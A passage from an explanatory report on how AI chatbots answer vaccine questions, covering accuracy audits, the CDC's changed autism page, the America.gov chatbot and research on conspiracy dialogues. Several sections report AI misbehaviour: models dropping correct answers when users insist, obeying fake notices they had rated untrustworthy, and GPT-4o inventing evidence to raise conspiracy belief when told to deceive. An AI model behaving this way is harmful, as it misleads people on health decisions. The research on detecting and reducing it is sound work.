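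The staff then asked for help refusing the vaccine. ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history to the doctor and offered to prepare questions, but gave no arguments for refusing. It also found a Philadelphia practice that accepts unvaccinated children. Ross does not name the model version or give a score, so the test shows only a little about how a late-2026 product behaves.

### The comparison on autism myths

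One study appears to contradict these results. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) report that AI models mistake more autism myths for facts than people do. In May 2025 they gave GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and 178 people in Spain the same 28 statements, 18 myths and ten facts. They report an error rate of 44.8% for the models and 36.2% for the people.

The study is weak evidence of how accurate chatbots are on vaccine questions because none of its 28 statements mentions vaccines. Most of the myths are about what autistic people are like, for example that they have no empathy or cannot keep up with school. The myth closest to a vaccine rumour is that screen use causes autism, and the models did better than people on it, according to the study.

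The headline figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Its item-by-item results show that people agreed with the myths about 22% of the time on average. Including their mistakes on the true statements raises the error rate only to about 24%, well short of the headline 36.2%. The researchers also scored people and models differently. They counted a person as wrong only for choosing "agree" or "strongly agree" with a myth, but converted the models' replies into percentages of agreement. A model that mildly disagreed with a myth might therefore have been marked partly wrong, while a person who gave the same answer would not. Almost nine in ten participants had a university degree, so their answers are a poor guide to what the general public believes.

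### Why the scores differ

| Test | When | Questions | Standard for a good answer | Result on vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit described by BMJ | February 2025 | 10, worded to draw out errors | Safe to follow, accurate, complete, no false balance | 78% unproblematic |
| Chen and colleagues | October 2024 and July 2025 | 1,886 multiple-choice | Matches the answer key | 80–86%, depending on language |
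| Siebielec and Raciborski | March 2026 | 90 multiple-choice | Matches the answer key | 86–98%, depending on chatbot |
| Ross | October 2026 | Informal questions from a doubtful parent | No formal scoring | Generally evidence-based |

A multiple-choice question lists the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it. A parent's open question offers no answers to choose from and may contain a false assumption. The tests with GPT-5 and those by Ross's colleagues suggest that chatbots can handle loaded questions well, but both used familiar rumours. Less familiar conspiracy claims may be harder for them to handle.

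How answers are scored affects measured accuracy just as much. Suppose someone asks whether COVID-19 vaccines protect against severe illness, and a chatbot replies, "Yes, studies show that they reduce the risk. Some doctors have questioned this, and many people prefer to rely on immunity from infection. It is worth weighing both sides." Every factual statement in this reply is true. A multiple-choice test would score only the "yes", which matches the answer key, and give full marks.

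The *BMJ Open* experts would probably have called the same reply problematic. They looked for false balance, which means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Grok's answer about COVID-19 and vaccines had this fault because it suggested a debate where scientists largely agree. The Warsaw reviewers might have objected that the reply has no statistics or sources. An answer would satisfy all three groups if it gave the size of the benefit, linked to the evidence and explained why infection is a riskier way to gain immunity.

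A model's age explains some of the variation in accuracy, but less than one might expect. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the odds of a correct answer were 1.57 times as high for the July 2025 group as for the October 2024 group. If the older models got a question right 80% of the time, the newer ones would get it right about 86% of the time. Yet GPT-4o, from the older group, was more accurate than GPT-4.5. The groups also came from different mixes of companies, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one product improved.

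Audits also go out of date quickly. By mid-October 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, developers had retired or begun to phase out eight of the 13 models in the benchmark. The answer key can become outdated too. Siebielec and Raciborski tested chatbots in March 2026 using questions and answers from May 2025, so a correct answer based on newer guidance could have lost a mark.

### What accuracy scores miss

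The best evidence that true but misleading statements can raise doubts about vaccines comes from social media. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in *Science* that compared misinformation flagged as false with content that raised questions about vaccines without being factually inaccurate. An example of such content is a true report that a healthy person died soon after an injection, with no mention of how many people die in any given fortnight anyway. The accurate but sceptical content increased vaccine scepticism 46 times as much as the flagged misinformation.

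The 46-fold difference is in total effect, which depends on how many people see the content as well as how strongly it affects each of them. The accurate but misleading stories reached far more people than the false ones, so the figure does not mean that one misleading story is 46 times as persuasive as one false story. The study also did not test chatbots, which answer one person at a time and do not spread posts through a network. It does show that checking for false statements can miss most of the harm.

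Checking a chatbot's responses against an answer key can miss unhelpful omissions as well as misleading emphasis. When Ross's colleagues asked for key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine, ChatGPT said it would separate papers on real adverse effects from discredited ones, then listed none. Its answer contained nothing false, and Ross counts the exchange as successful resistance to a loaded request. But MMR does have real, mostly minor side effects, and a parent who already suspects that doctors hide them might take the missing list as confirmation.

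An accurate answer can also fail because of its tone, which a multiple-choice test would not measure. Li and colleagues distinguish doubts based on statistics from doubts based on personal stories, and argue that answering a story with numbers may seem dismissive even when the numbers are right. For a mother whose nephew stopped talking after his injection, a useful reply might first acknowledge what the family went through and then explain that signs of autism often appear at the age when children have their MMR vaccine.

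Average scores also treat all mistakes alike, so a wrong answer about which agency monitors vaccine safety lowers a model's score as much as a wrong answer about pregnancy. Most tests record only one answer to each question, although the same chatbot may answer differently the next time. Chen and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, but consumer products may not use it.

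Finally, these tests leave out the user. Eickhoff describes a February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots working alone gave the right medical answer almost 95% of the time. People who used the same chatbots reached it less than 35% of the time, no more often than people who did not use one. The study did not concern vaccines, and a yes-or-no question about a rumour is simpler than diagnosing a patient. But a parent still has to describe the situation, notice which part of the answer applies to their child and remember it at the clinic.

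## Which authority a chatbot follows when official advice is disputed

Developers often tell chatbots to base health answers on official sources, and researchers usually grade chatbots' answers against official sources too. Developers and researchers are both assuming that health agencies follow the evidence. Since November 2025 the CDC has departed from the evidence on autism, so a chatbot that accurately repeats a US government page can now mislead a parent.

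### The CDC's page on autism

In *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), the CDC told parents that researchers had found no link between any vaccine ingredient and autism. A large heading read "Vaccines do not cause autism." On 19 November 2025, the agency replaced the text. The new version opens by saying that "Vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that researchers have yet to exclude infant vaccines as a cause. It also says that health authorities ignored studies supporting a link.

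The CDC kept the page's old heading but added an asterisk. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements*, a note at the bottom originally explained that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, had cast the deciding vote to advance Kennedy's appointment as health secretary. By September 2026, the CDC had replaced that note with one stating that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. A program that copies one passage at a time could therefore take opposite answers from the same page.

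The government's stated reason is the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that the information they publish is objective and sound. For the vaccines babies receive in their first months, the CDC cites reviews from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. For MMR, the agency acknowledges that reviewers found no association and rated the evidence as strong, but it objects that the studies were observational and had serious flaws. It promises to update the page when the health department finishes a new assessment of the causes of autism.

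The reviews exist, and the agency is right on the narrow point that researchers have studied MMR and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, much more than they have studied each infant vaccine separately. But a shortage of studies is not a sign of harm, and no amount of research can rule out every possible effect.

The evidence the CDC offers for a link is also weak. The 2012 reviewers found one study on autism and the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, and it reported an association. They considered it rather than ignoring it, but discounted it because it relied on passively collected reports of possible side effects and had no unvaccinated children for comparison. The agency also cites a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines. That study found no increase in neurodevelopmental disorders, but the agency picks out a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome from one supplementary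 figure. Researchers who divide their data in many ways will find some differences by chance.

Medical bodies rejected the CDC's change to its messaging on vaccines and autism. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), called the evidence "clear and unambiguous" in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. Since 1998, researchers in seven countries have carried out 40 high-quality studies covering 5.6 million people and found no link between vaccines and autism. According to the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Autism?*, the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence favours rejecting a causal link with either MMR or thimerosal. WHO reviewed research published through 2025 and also found no causal link. The CDC page notes that autism diagnoses rose along with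 the number of infant vaccines, but many researchers attribute the rise in diagnoses to a broader definition of autism and better detection.

Debra Houry, the CDC's former chief medical officer, said the agency's scientists had no part in the new text. Kennedy told *The New York Times* he had personally ordered it, according to an article reprinted by POZ. In the same article, the virologist Angela Rasmussen predicted that the page "will be cited as evidence, even though it's completely invented". She meant by campaigners and officials, but a chatbot that searches the web can also cite the page.

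The CDC's new wording could matter most to people who are undecided. In KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025), 63% of adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines had been proven to cause autism, but fewer than 5% thought it was definitely true. Most were unsure, and an official statement that nobody has ruled out a link gives them a reason to remain so.

### The childhood vaccine schedule

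The childhood vaccine schedule is a set of recommendations, whereas whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact. In 2026 it became hard to say which version of the schedule applied. In January the CDC moved several vaccines from a universal recommendation to shared clinical decision-making. CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* reports a reduction from 17 recommended immunizations to 11.

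The AAP and others sued the government, arguing that it had broken the law on how agencies make decisions by changing the schedule and by remaking the CDC's vaccine advisory panel. In March a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a policy while a case continues, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports.

President Trump tried again to reduce the number of recommended childhood vaccines on 10 August, when he issued an executive order telling the CDC to align its schedule with an assessment that calls for fewer of them. *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) reports that the order also calls for splitting the MMR vaccine into separate injections and presses states to loosen their requirements. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* adds that the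 order asks parents and doctors to space vaccines out, which would leave children unprotected for longer.

The health department said the order built on a reassessment it had announced in January. Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism, although the order does not directly mention autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that the White House did not answer questions about what research informed Trump's view, and that Kennedy's own research project had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link.

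The administration was working to carry out the order by mid-August, but the legal dispute continued. On 5 October New York and Vermont joined more than a dozen states already suing over the vaccine changes. The next day the administration asked a federal appeals court to lift the block on Kennedy's appointees to the advisory panel. Viral Truths, a vaccine information website, includes both October events in its news collection.

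A parent who asks how many vaccines the government recommends therefore needs an answer that includes a date, the recommending body and the status of the court case. A chatbot that relies on text from December 2025 would miss all three changes. One that found only a news story from January would present a schedule that a judge later blocked.

### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 such sources and that Google is a technology partner. Users can speak their questions, which could help people who read poorly.

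Céline Gounder, a physician and epidemiologist who reports for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics within about a day of its launch. Gounder found some answers correct and others wrong. One person's 37 questions are not enough to estimate the chatbot's error rate reliably, especially since its answers were changing by the hour.

Another early test shows that a chatbot relying on government sources does not always repeat the government's claims. When he signed the August order, Trump said the country was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that America.gov contradicted this claim. The chatbot explained that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians, and that combination vaccines mean children need fewer injections than the number of diseases covered. It also cited CDC material about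 protecting children from 14 diseases before the age of two, which probably predates the January changes. Thousands of official pages, written over many years, will often contradict each other, so the chatbot's answer depends on which ones its search finds.

The chatbot was also inconsistent about which questions it would answer. On launch day it gave official figures that contradicted Trump on grocery prices, refused the same question that afternoon, and was answering similar questions again by evening. A day later it declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election, which it had addressed at launch, but still corrected a claim about inflation. Legum blames the administration for the refusals, but The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) says it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings. The refusals concerned politics and prices,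 not vaccines, but they show that a government chatbot can stop correcting a false claim without notice.

### One question, three chatbots

Suppose the mother of a two-month-old asks three chatbots, "Do baby vaccines cause autism?" The answers that follow are invented.

| Chatbot | What it works from | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Government pages only | The current CDC page | "The CDC says studies have not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. Research is under way. Talk to your doctor." |
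| Many sources | The CDC, medical bodies, WHO, other countries' agencies and news reports | "No. Large studies have found no link. The CDC changed its page in 2025 to say that a link has not been ruled out, but medical bodies reject that change." |
| No retrieval | Training text, mostly from before November 2025 | "No. Large studies have found no link, and the CDC says vaccines do not cause autism." |

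An engineer checking the government-only answer against the retrieved page would find that every sentence matched, but the mother would come away thinking that scientists suspect a danger. If the search had retrieved only the old heading, the same chatbot might have told her that vaccines do not cause autism.

An answer drawn from many sources is the most useful, but it depends on how the chatbot ranks them. A chatbot that favours government websites might put the CDC's wording first. One that gives every source equal weight might tell users that experts disagree, which would be false balance.

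The chatbot without retrieval reaches the right conclusion but misreports the CDC's current position. If the mother checks the CDC page, she will find that it contradicts the answer. She may then stop trusting the chatbot, and she may also decide that officials used to lie. KFF found that people online often present changes in official guidance as proof that earlier statements were lies.

A purpose-built chatbot could give any of these answers. If it fetches the CDC page live, it will pick up the new wording as soon as the page changes. Using a stored copy of the old page would protect the chatbot from that change, but the chatbot would also miss a genuine safety warning until somebody updated the copy.

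### Have chatbots' answers changed?

No published study appears to compare chatbots' answers on vaccines and autism before and after November 2025. The closest evidence is an informal test of ChatGPT in October 2026, which Ross describes. ChatGPT cited the CDC's advice on when children should have their two measles doses but still correctly told the testers that the vaccine does not cause autism.

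However, that test covered the easier case, because the staff asked about the measles vaccine, and even the CDC's new page says reviewers found no association for it. The page casts more doubt on the vaccines babies receive earlier, but Ross does not list a question about those. The Warsaw audit by Siebielec and Raciborski also came after the change, but its questions and answers came from a Polish public health website.

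Researchers could still run much of the missing experiment because copies of the old CDC page survive. They could give the same model the old page, the new page or neither, ask it the same questions and compare the answers. They would have to choose the answer key carefully, because if they took it from today's CDC page, they would mark a chatbot wrong for saying that vaccines do not cause autism.

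### Choosing among authorities

A developer's simplest policy is to follow the national health authority. This makes answers predictable, and the authority usually has the best information on practical matters such as which vaccines the local clinic offers. It also keeps a technology company from overruling a government that voters can remove. But it lets a health minister change the advice millions of people receive by editing one official page.

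Following the consensus of many expert bodies protects against that. Medical organisations and federal agencies used to give broadly the same vaccine advice, so it rarely mattered which one a chatbot followed. By 2025 they disagreed about COVID-19 boosters. In a July 2025 poll, KFF found that 83% of adults trusted their own doctor for vaccine information, while 57% trusted the CDC. A developer that sides with the medical organisations still has to decide which bodies count, and people who already distrust experts may see that choice as the censorship they expected. Expert bodies can also be wrong. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO insisted that the virus was not airborne, and later changed its position.

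A chatbot could instead weigh the studies itself. That would help with the autism page, whose argument fails on a close reading of the research it cites. But the page contains references, dates and technical terms, and a model may mistake these for good evidence. Such mistakes could spread beyond the conversation. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) cites research suggesting that people are more willing to share a false claim when it is attributed to an authoritative source.

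The best policy probably depends on the question. For factual questions, a chatbot should start with what the research found and briefly mention the CDC's position, so that the parent is not surprised by it later. For questions about the vaccine schedule, it should name the body making the recommendation and give the date. Short answers are especially important for people with limited health literacy, who may take a long account of the dispute to mean that nobody knows the answer.

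### Users outside the United States

This dispute also reaches people outside the United States. Two days after the CDC changed its page, a Kenyan newspaper carried AFP's *US health agency edits website to reflect anti-vax views* (2025). Rather than follow the CDC, health agencies in Britain, Canada, Mexico and countries in Europe have stood by the statement that vaccines do not cause autism, as Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation told KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. A mother in Nairobi who asks a general-purpose chatbot in English may still get an answer based on the CDC's page, because so much English-language health information comes from the United States.

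The Center for Global Development warns that doubts spreading from the January changes to the schedule could lead to missed doses abroad. It points to the hepatitis B and rotavirus vaccines, which are routine for children in much of the world. Hepatitis B often becomes a lifelong infection when a baby catches it at birth, so the early dose matters most where many mothers carry the virus. "Decide with your doctor" is poor advice for a mother who carries it if her country recommends the vaccine for every baby and she has no doctor to ask.

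American vaccine schedules were a poor guide for many countries even before the dispute. Many of these countries, for example, give newborns a tuberculosis vaccine that American babies do not routinely receive. To avoid giving American advice to a family elsewhere, a chatbot can ask where the child lives and then use that country's schedule.

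## How chatbots respond to conspiracy claims and leading questions

Conspiracy claims are difficult to answer because citing a reliable authority does little to persuade someone who thinks the authorities are lying. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) defines a conspiracy theory as a claim that two or more people have secretly coordinated to bring something about, in a matter of public interest. Some of these claims have turned out to be true, so a chatbot cannot dismiss one just because it alleges a plot.

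### One claim, four kinds of answer

Research can answer the question "Do vaccines affect fertility?" The claim "Vaccines are a plan to sterilise our people" concerns the same biology but adds a motive, which can make ordinary facts look suspicious. The claim also discredits the health ministry and the researchers in advance, because they would be part of the plan. Because the user states it as settled, the easiest reply for a chatbot is to agree. No routine vaccine sterilises people, but the fear has some historical basis. In the 1990s, for example, Peru's government sterilised many poor women without proper consent.

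A chatbot could affirm the claim, perhaps by replying that "researchers have raised concerns". It could also hedge by replying, "Some people believe this, but health authorities deny it. Look at both sides." This hedge creates false balance, and the user already expected the authorities to deny the claim.

A refutation might be: "No. Hundreds of millions of women who were vaccinated as girls have gone on to have children." This is correct, but the user's real worry may be why strangers bring free vaccines to the door when the local clinic has no painkillers.

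Asking "Which vaccine was this about, and what did you hear?" could bring out that worry. But if the chatbot replies only with a question, a frightened person may think it is avoiding an answer. The chatbot can prevent this by saying no first and then asking.

### Questions from a conspiracy scale

Researchers measure belief in vaccine conspiracies with the Vaccine Conspiracy Beliefs Scale, a questionnaire of seven statements, including that drug companies cover up the dangers of vaccines and that safety data are often fabricated. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, a study led from Purdue University, turned the statements into questions about the HPV vaccine, in the language of young adults, and added popular Google searches. In February 2025, researchers posing as a 22-year-old man or woman held two conversations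 of 21 to 24 questions with each of four chatbots.

None of the answers opposed vaccination, and the researchers found no false statistics. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Docus usually supported the vaccine, while Claude was most often neutral. The chatbots tended to acknowledge the user's doubts. DeepSeek, for instance, said it was understandable that some people felt lied to about safety, but did not agree that anyone had lied. The researchers think a neutral tone may build trust with hesitant people, but they did not test this.

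On average, the answers required between an eleventh-grade and a college reading level, above the researchers' eighth-grade cutoff for a general audience. DeepSeek's answers averaged 510 words.

The chatbots were also vague on one question that called for a firm answer. The researchers asked whether someone should have the HPV vaccine again after a life-threatening allergic reaction to it. Standard guidance is that they should not. The researchers report that every chatbot referred the user to a professional and none directly advised against another dose, although the paper elsewhere quotes a Docus answer that does advise stopping. A user who suspects chatbots of promoting vaccines regardless of the risk could cite this vagueness as proof.

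Some of the sources were out of date or had disappeared. ChatGPT answered a fertility question with studies from 2018 and 2019, which missed the researchers' five-year cutoff. This is a minor fault, since a fertility study does not become wrong with age. When the researchers checked the sources several weeks later, some pages were gone, mostly from the CDC's website, which they suspect the new US administration had reorganised. These dead links are more serious, because a missing government page about vaccine safety gives someone who already believes in a cover-up another reason to believe it.

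Eight conversations are a small sample, and the researchers worked through a prepared list and never argued back. One of the researchers had received research funding from Merck, which makes an HPV vaccine. But the main result fits the later tests, in which GPT-5 and two other models rejected every vaccine myth.

Chatbots differ more in whether they will write falsehoods on request. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2025, Claude and ChatGPT produced no health disinformation, while Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all produced some.

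### When the user keeps insisting

People who believe a false claim may well argue when a chatbot corrects them, which increases the risk of sycophancy. Jordan Rodriguez of the University of Arizona and colleagues tested this by repeating each of 100 false statements 50 times within a single conversation. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that ChatGPT 3.5 endorsed three of the statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition. It sometimes switched back and forth between agreeing and disagreeing.

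The other six models endorsed the false statement much less often, from 0.08% of replies for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Obscure statements, which returned few Google results, made up 18% of the prompts but 23% of the endorsements. This suggests that chatbots may also do worse on local rumours, which may have no published rebuttal.

A test from November 2026 looks more worrying. UNESCO and University College London got correct answers about climate change from fifteen models and then disputed those answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026), every model eventually adopted a mistaken view from the user, though not on every question. The two results are compatible because Rodriguez's team counted the share of replies that endorsed a falsehood, while the climate test recorded whether a model ever gave way. A model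 that gives way once in a thousand replies would therefore fail the climate test despite an excellent score on Rodriguez's measure. Neither team tested vaccine claims specifically, but the models gave way on climate science even though it, too, has plenty of published rebuttals.

Models sometimes go along with claims they can identify as false. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which models accepted false premises that they had the knowledge to reject. In its own experiments, three models rated false health claims more than two points lower for credibility than genuine health news on a seven-point scale. But when the researchers gave five models fake notices, such as demands for payment, and asked them to act, the models often obeyed notices they had just rated untrustworthy, at rates ranging from 27% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 99% for Qwen3-14B.

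These figures do not measure how often a chatbot would endorse a vaccine conspiracy, because paying a fake bill is not the same as agreeing with a rumour. The models carried out harmful requests 15 percentage points less often on average when they had to rate the notice's credibility first. This suggests that making a chatbot check the premise of a question before answering could be a safeguard. However, a simple warning about misinformation cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its correct handling of genuine notices from 89% to 48%. An overly wary vaccine chatbot might similarly dismiss a true report of a side effect.

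New rumours are probably the hardest for chatbots to handle. Kanaan and colleagues cite research showing that models are more easily misled about events after their training. Retrieval should help, but how much depends on what the search finds. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake images and false claims then circulating online, which concerned wars and the royal family rather than health. Some models repeated the misinformation even after Full Fact had published corrections.

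Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often chatbots agree with vaccine conspiracy claims in real use. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that only the company running a chatbot can see its conversations. They describe a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not recover what the chatbot had told him.

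### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had been too general. Believers often know many details about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. For decades, many psychologists had instead thought that facts could do little to change these beliefs because they met emotional needs such as a sense of control.

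The researchers asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence and rate their belief from 0 to 100. They gave these answers to GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to persuade the person out of the belief. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with the model, lasting about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated.

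In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, a difference slightly larger than the typical spread of scores (Cohen's d = 1.15). About 27% of believers in the treatment group finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. The reduction in the first experiment had not faded when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

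These exact figures need some caution. In 2026 *Science*, which had published the trial, issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its rules for excluding participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which lowered the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. They still find a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months.

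The trial's closest result to vaccines is that belief in conspiracy theories about the COVID-19 pandemic fell by 11.8 points more than in the control group. This category covers the whole pandemic, not just the vaccines, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone later got vaccinated.

The effect was much smaller, only 5.8 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. People who trusted institutions and AI changed their minds more, so the method works less well on people with the kind of distrust that sustains conspiracy theories. Education made no consistent difference. But everyone in the trial could write out a theory and its supporting evidence and read the replies, so the trial provides little evidence about people with weak reading skills.

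Several later studies support the main finding:

- Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reproduced the result with students in two independent experiments, as he told Retraction Watch for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.
- Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, obtained a similar effect with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1,224 participants.
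- Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method on 789 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. It worked even on theories that were only days old.
- *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested 955 people to see whether the messenger mattered. The dialogues worked whether or not people recognised the speaker as an AI, as Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.
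- *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the dialogue, with 1,297 participants, and found that most of them worked.

Penn Engineering reports that the Pennsylvania team objected to weak comparisons. The same objection applies here, because a conversation about an unrelated topic is easy to outperform. Good arguments may matter more than whether a chatbot delivers them.

Research on other methods suggests what a good argument contains. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pools 56 samples with nearly 28,000 people. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports that checking a theory's specific dates and numbers works better than encouraging general scepticism, and that offering another explanation for the events also helps. Countering vaccine myths reduces belief in vaccine conspiracies but probably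 has little effect on belief in other conspiracies. In response to the sterilisation rumour, a chatbot might explain, if this is true, that the clinic has free vaccines but still no painkillers because the vaccine donor funds only that campaign.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. The researchers told a model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

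The standard version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily, and raised belief by 11.9 points. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure. A second conversation, in which the model corrected its own false claims, lowered this to 10%.

People liked the model better when it misled them, rating its arguments as stronger, its information as more novel and its manner as more cooperative. One likely reason is that the misleading version agreed with an idea they already found plausible, while the debunking version challenged it.

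Other results were more encouraging. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers gave these corrections straight after the conversation and admitted the deception, whereas a parent misled by a chatbot at home would get no correction.

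Safeguards also helped. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were explicitly false fell from 23% to 6%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Debunking worked about as well as before. The remaining effect suggests that a model can still mislead people with mostly true statements. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy.

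Because the models in these experiments were instructed to deceive, the results show what a model can do, but not that ordinary chatbots often behave this way. Still, like many vaccine-hesitant people, the participants were undecided rather than convinced.

### Deciding when to ask a question

To persuade someone, a chatbot needs to know what they believe and why. Participants in the 2024 trial wrote this down in advance, but an ordinary user may type only a few words. *Ask or Answer* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide when to ask for more information and when to give a correction.

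1. The chatbot starts with a false health claim from social media and a user's reaction to it.
2. At each turn in a set of practice conversations, another AI model scores the correction the chatbot could give immediately. The score, from 0 to 1, averages three ratings: how well the reply suits the user's health literacy and strength of belief, how clear its evidence is to that user, and how useful its suggested next steps are.
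3. The researchers compare this with the best score the chatbot could reach later if it asked a question first, which they take from practice conversations that continued from the same point.
4. They subtract a cost for asking, which grows with the number of questions already asked.
5. Training then favours whichever choice has the higher value.

In symbols, the chatbot should ask when

*R*(later) − *R*(now) > *c* × *n*

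where *R* is the score, *n* is the number of questions so far and *c* is the cost per question, set at 0.01. Suppose the chatbot has asked one question, a correction now would score 0.62, and another question should raise that to 0.70. The gain of 0.08 exceeds the cost of 0.01, so it should ask. If it has already asked three questions and expects to gain only 0.02, the cost of 0.03 is higher and it should answer. When the researchers set the cost to zero, the chatbot asked too many questions and its score fell to 0.51.

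GPT-4o-mini played the users, who came in nine types. The researchers combined three levels of health literacy with three levels of belief:

| Health literacy | How the simulated user talks | Belief | How the simulated user reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional (basic understanding) | Short everyday words, personal stories | Strong | Defends the claim |
| Interactive (can act on information) | Some interest in proof and sources | Hesitant | Sounds torn |
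| Critical (can analyse information) | Refers to study design and evidence quality | Open | Considers good evidence |

The chatbot never saw these labels and inferred what it could from the conversation. Song and colleagues tested the method with three small models on three collections of health misinformation. The method scored 0.71 to 0.73 overall, after a penalty for asking questions, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for chatbots that answered straight away. Most of that gain came from asking any questions at all, since chatbots that always asked a fixed number scored 0.68 to 0.72, although they needed about five turns instead of three and a half. Users with basic health literacy still got lower-scoring replies (0.65 to 0.68) than those with critical literacy (0.74 to 0.77).

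The score also leaves out accuracy, which the researchers measured separately. They conclude that the method did not make replies less reliable, but their results for one model, Gemma, contradict this. When Gemma asked a fixed number of questions, 1% to 3% of its replies contained a factual error, compared with 8% to 14% under the new method. A chatbot could therefore suit its audience better while giving more of them false information.

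Simulated users also limit what the study can establish. GPT-4o-mini can imitate someone with basic literacy by writing short sentences, but it doesn't have that person's difficulty reading the reply. Real users may also lose patience, run out of phone credit or worry about who will read their answers. Three doctoral students checked 100 of the conversations and rated the simulated users 3.9 out of 5 for matching their assigned type. Even if the match were perfect, the study would show only that an AI judge found the replies suitable. It would not show whether real people believed the rumour less after reading them.

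Song and colleagues asked six people with different levels of literacy and belief to compare replies. Overall, the participants preferred the new method's replies to those based on a fixed number of questions about 80% of the time. The exception was a person with basic health literacy and a strong belief, who found the fixed-question replies easier to follow, less confrontational and less reliant on official institutions.

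## How chatbots respond to religious objections to vaccines

A chatbot cannot answer every objection to vaccines by correcting a medical myth. Yusran, a businessman in Makassar, Indonesia, has not vaccinated any of his five children because he worries that the ingredients are not halal, or permissible in Islam, according to AFP's *Vitamins over vaccines misinformation entrenched amid Indonesia measles surge* (2026). Manufacturers do use pig products to make some vaccines, so a chatbot would be wrong to tell him he has fallen for a rumour.

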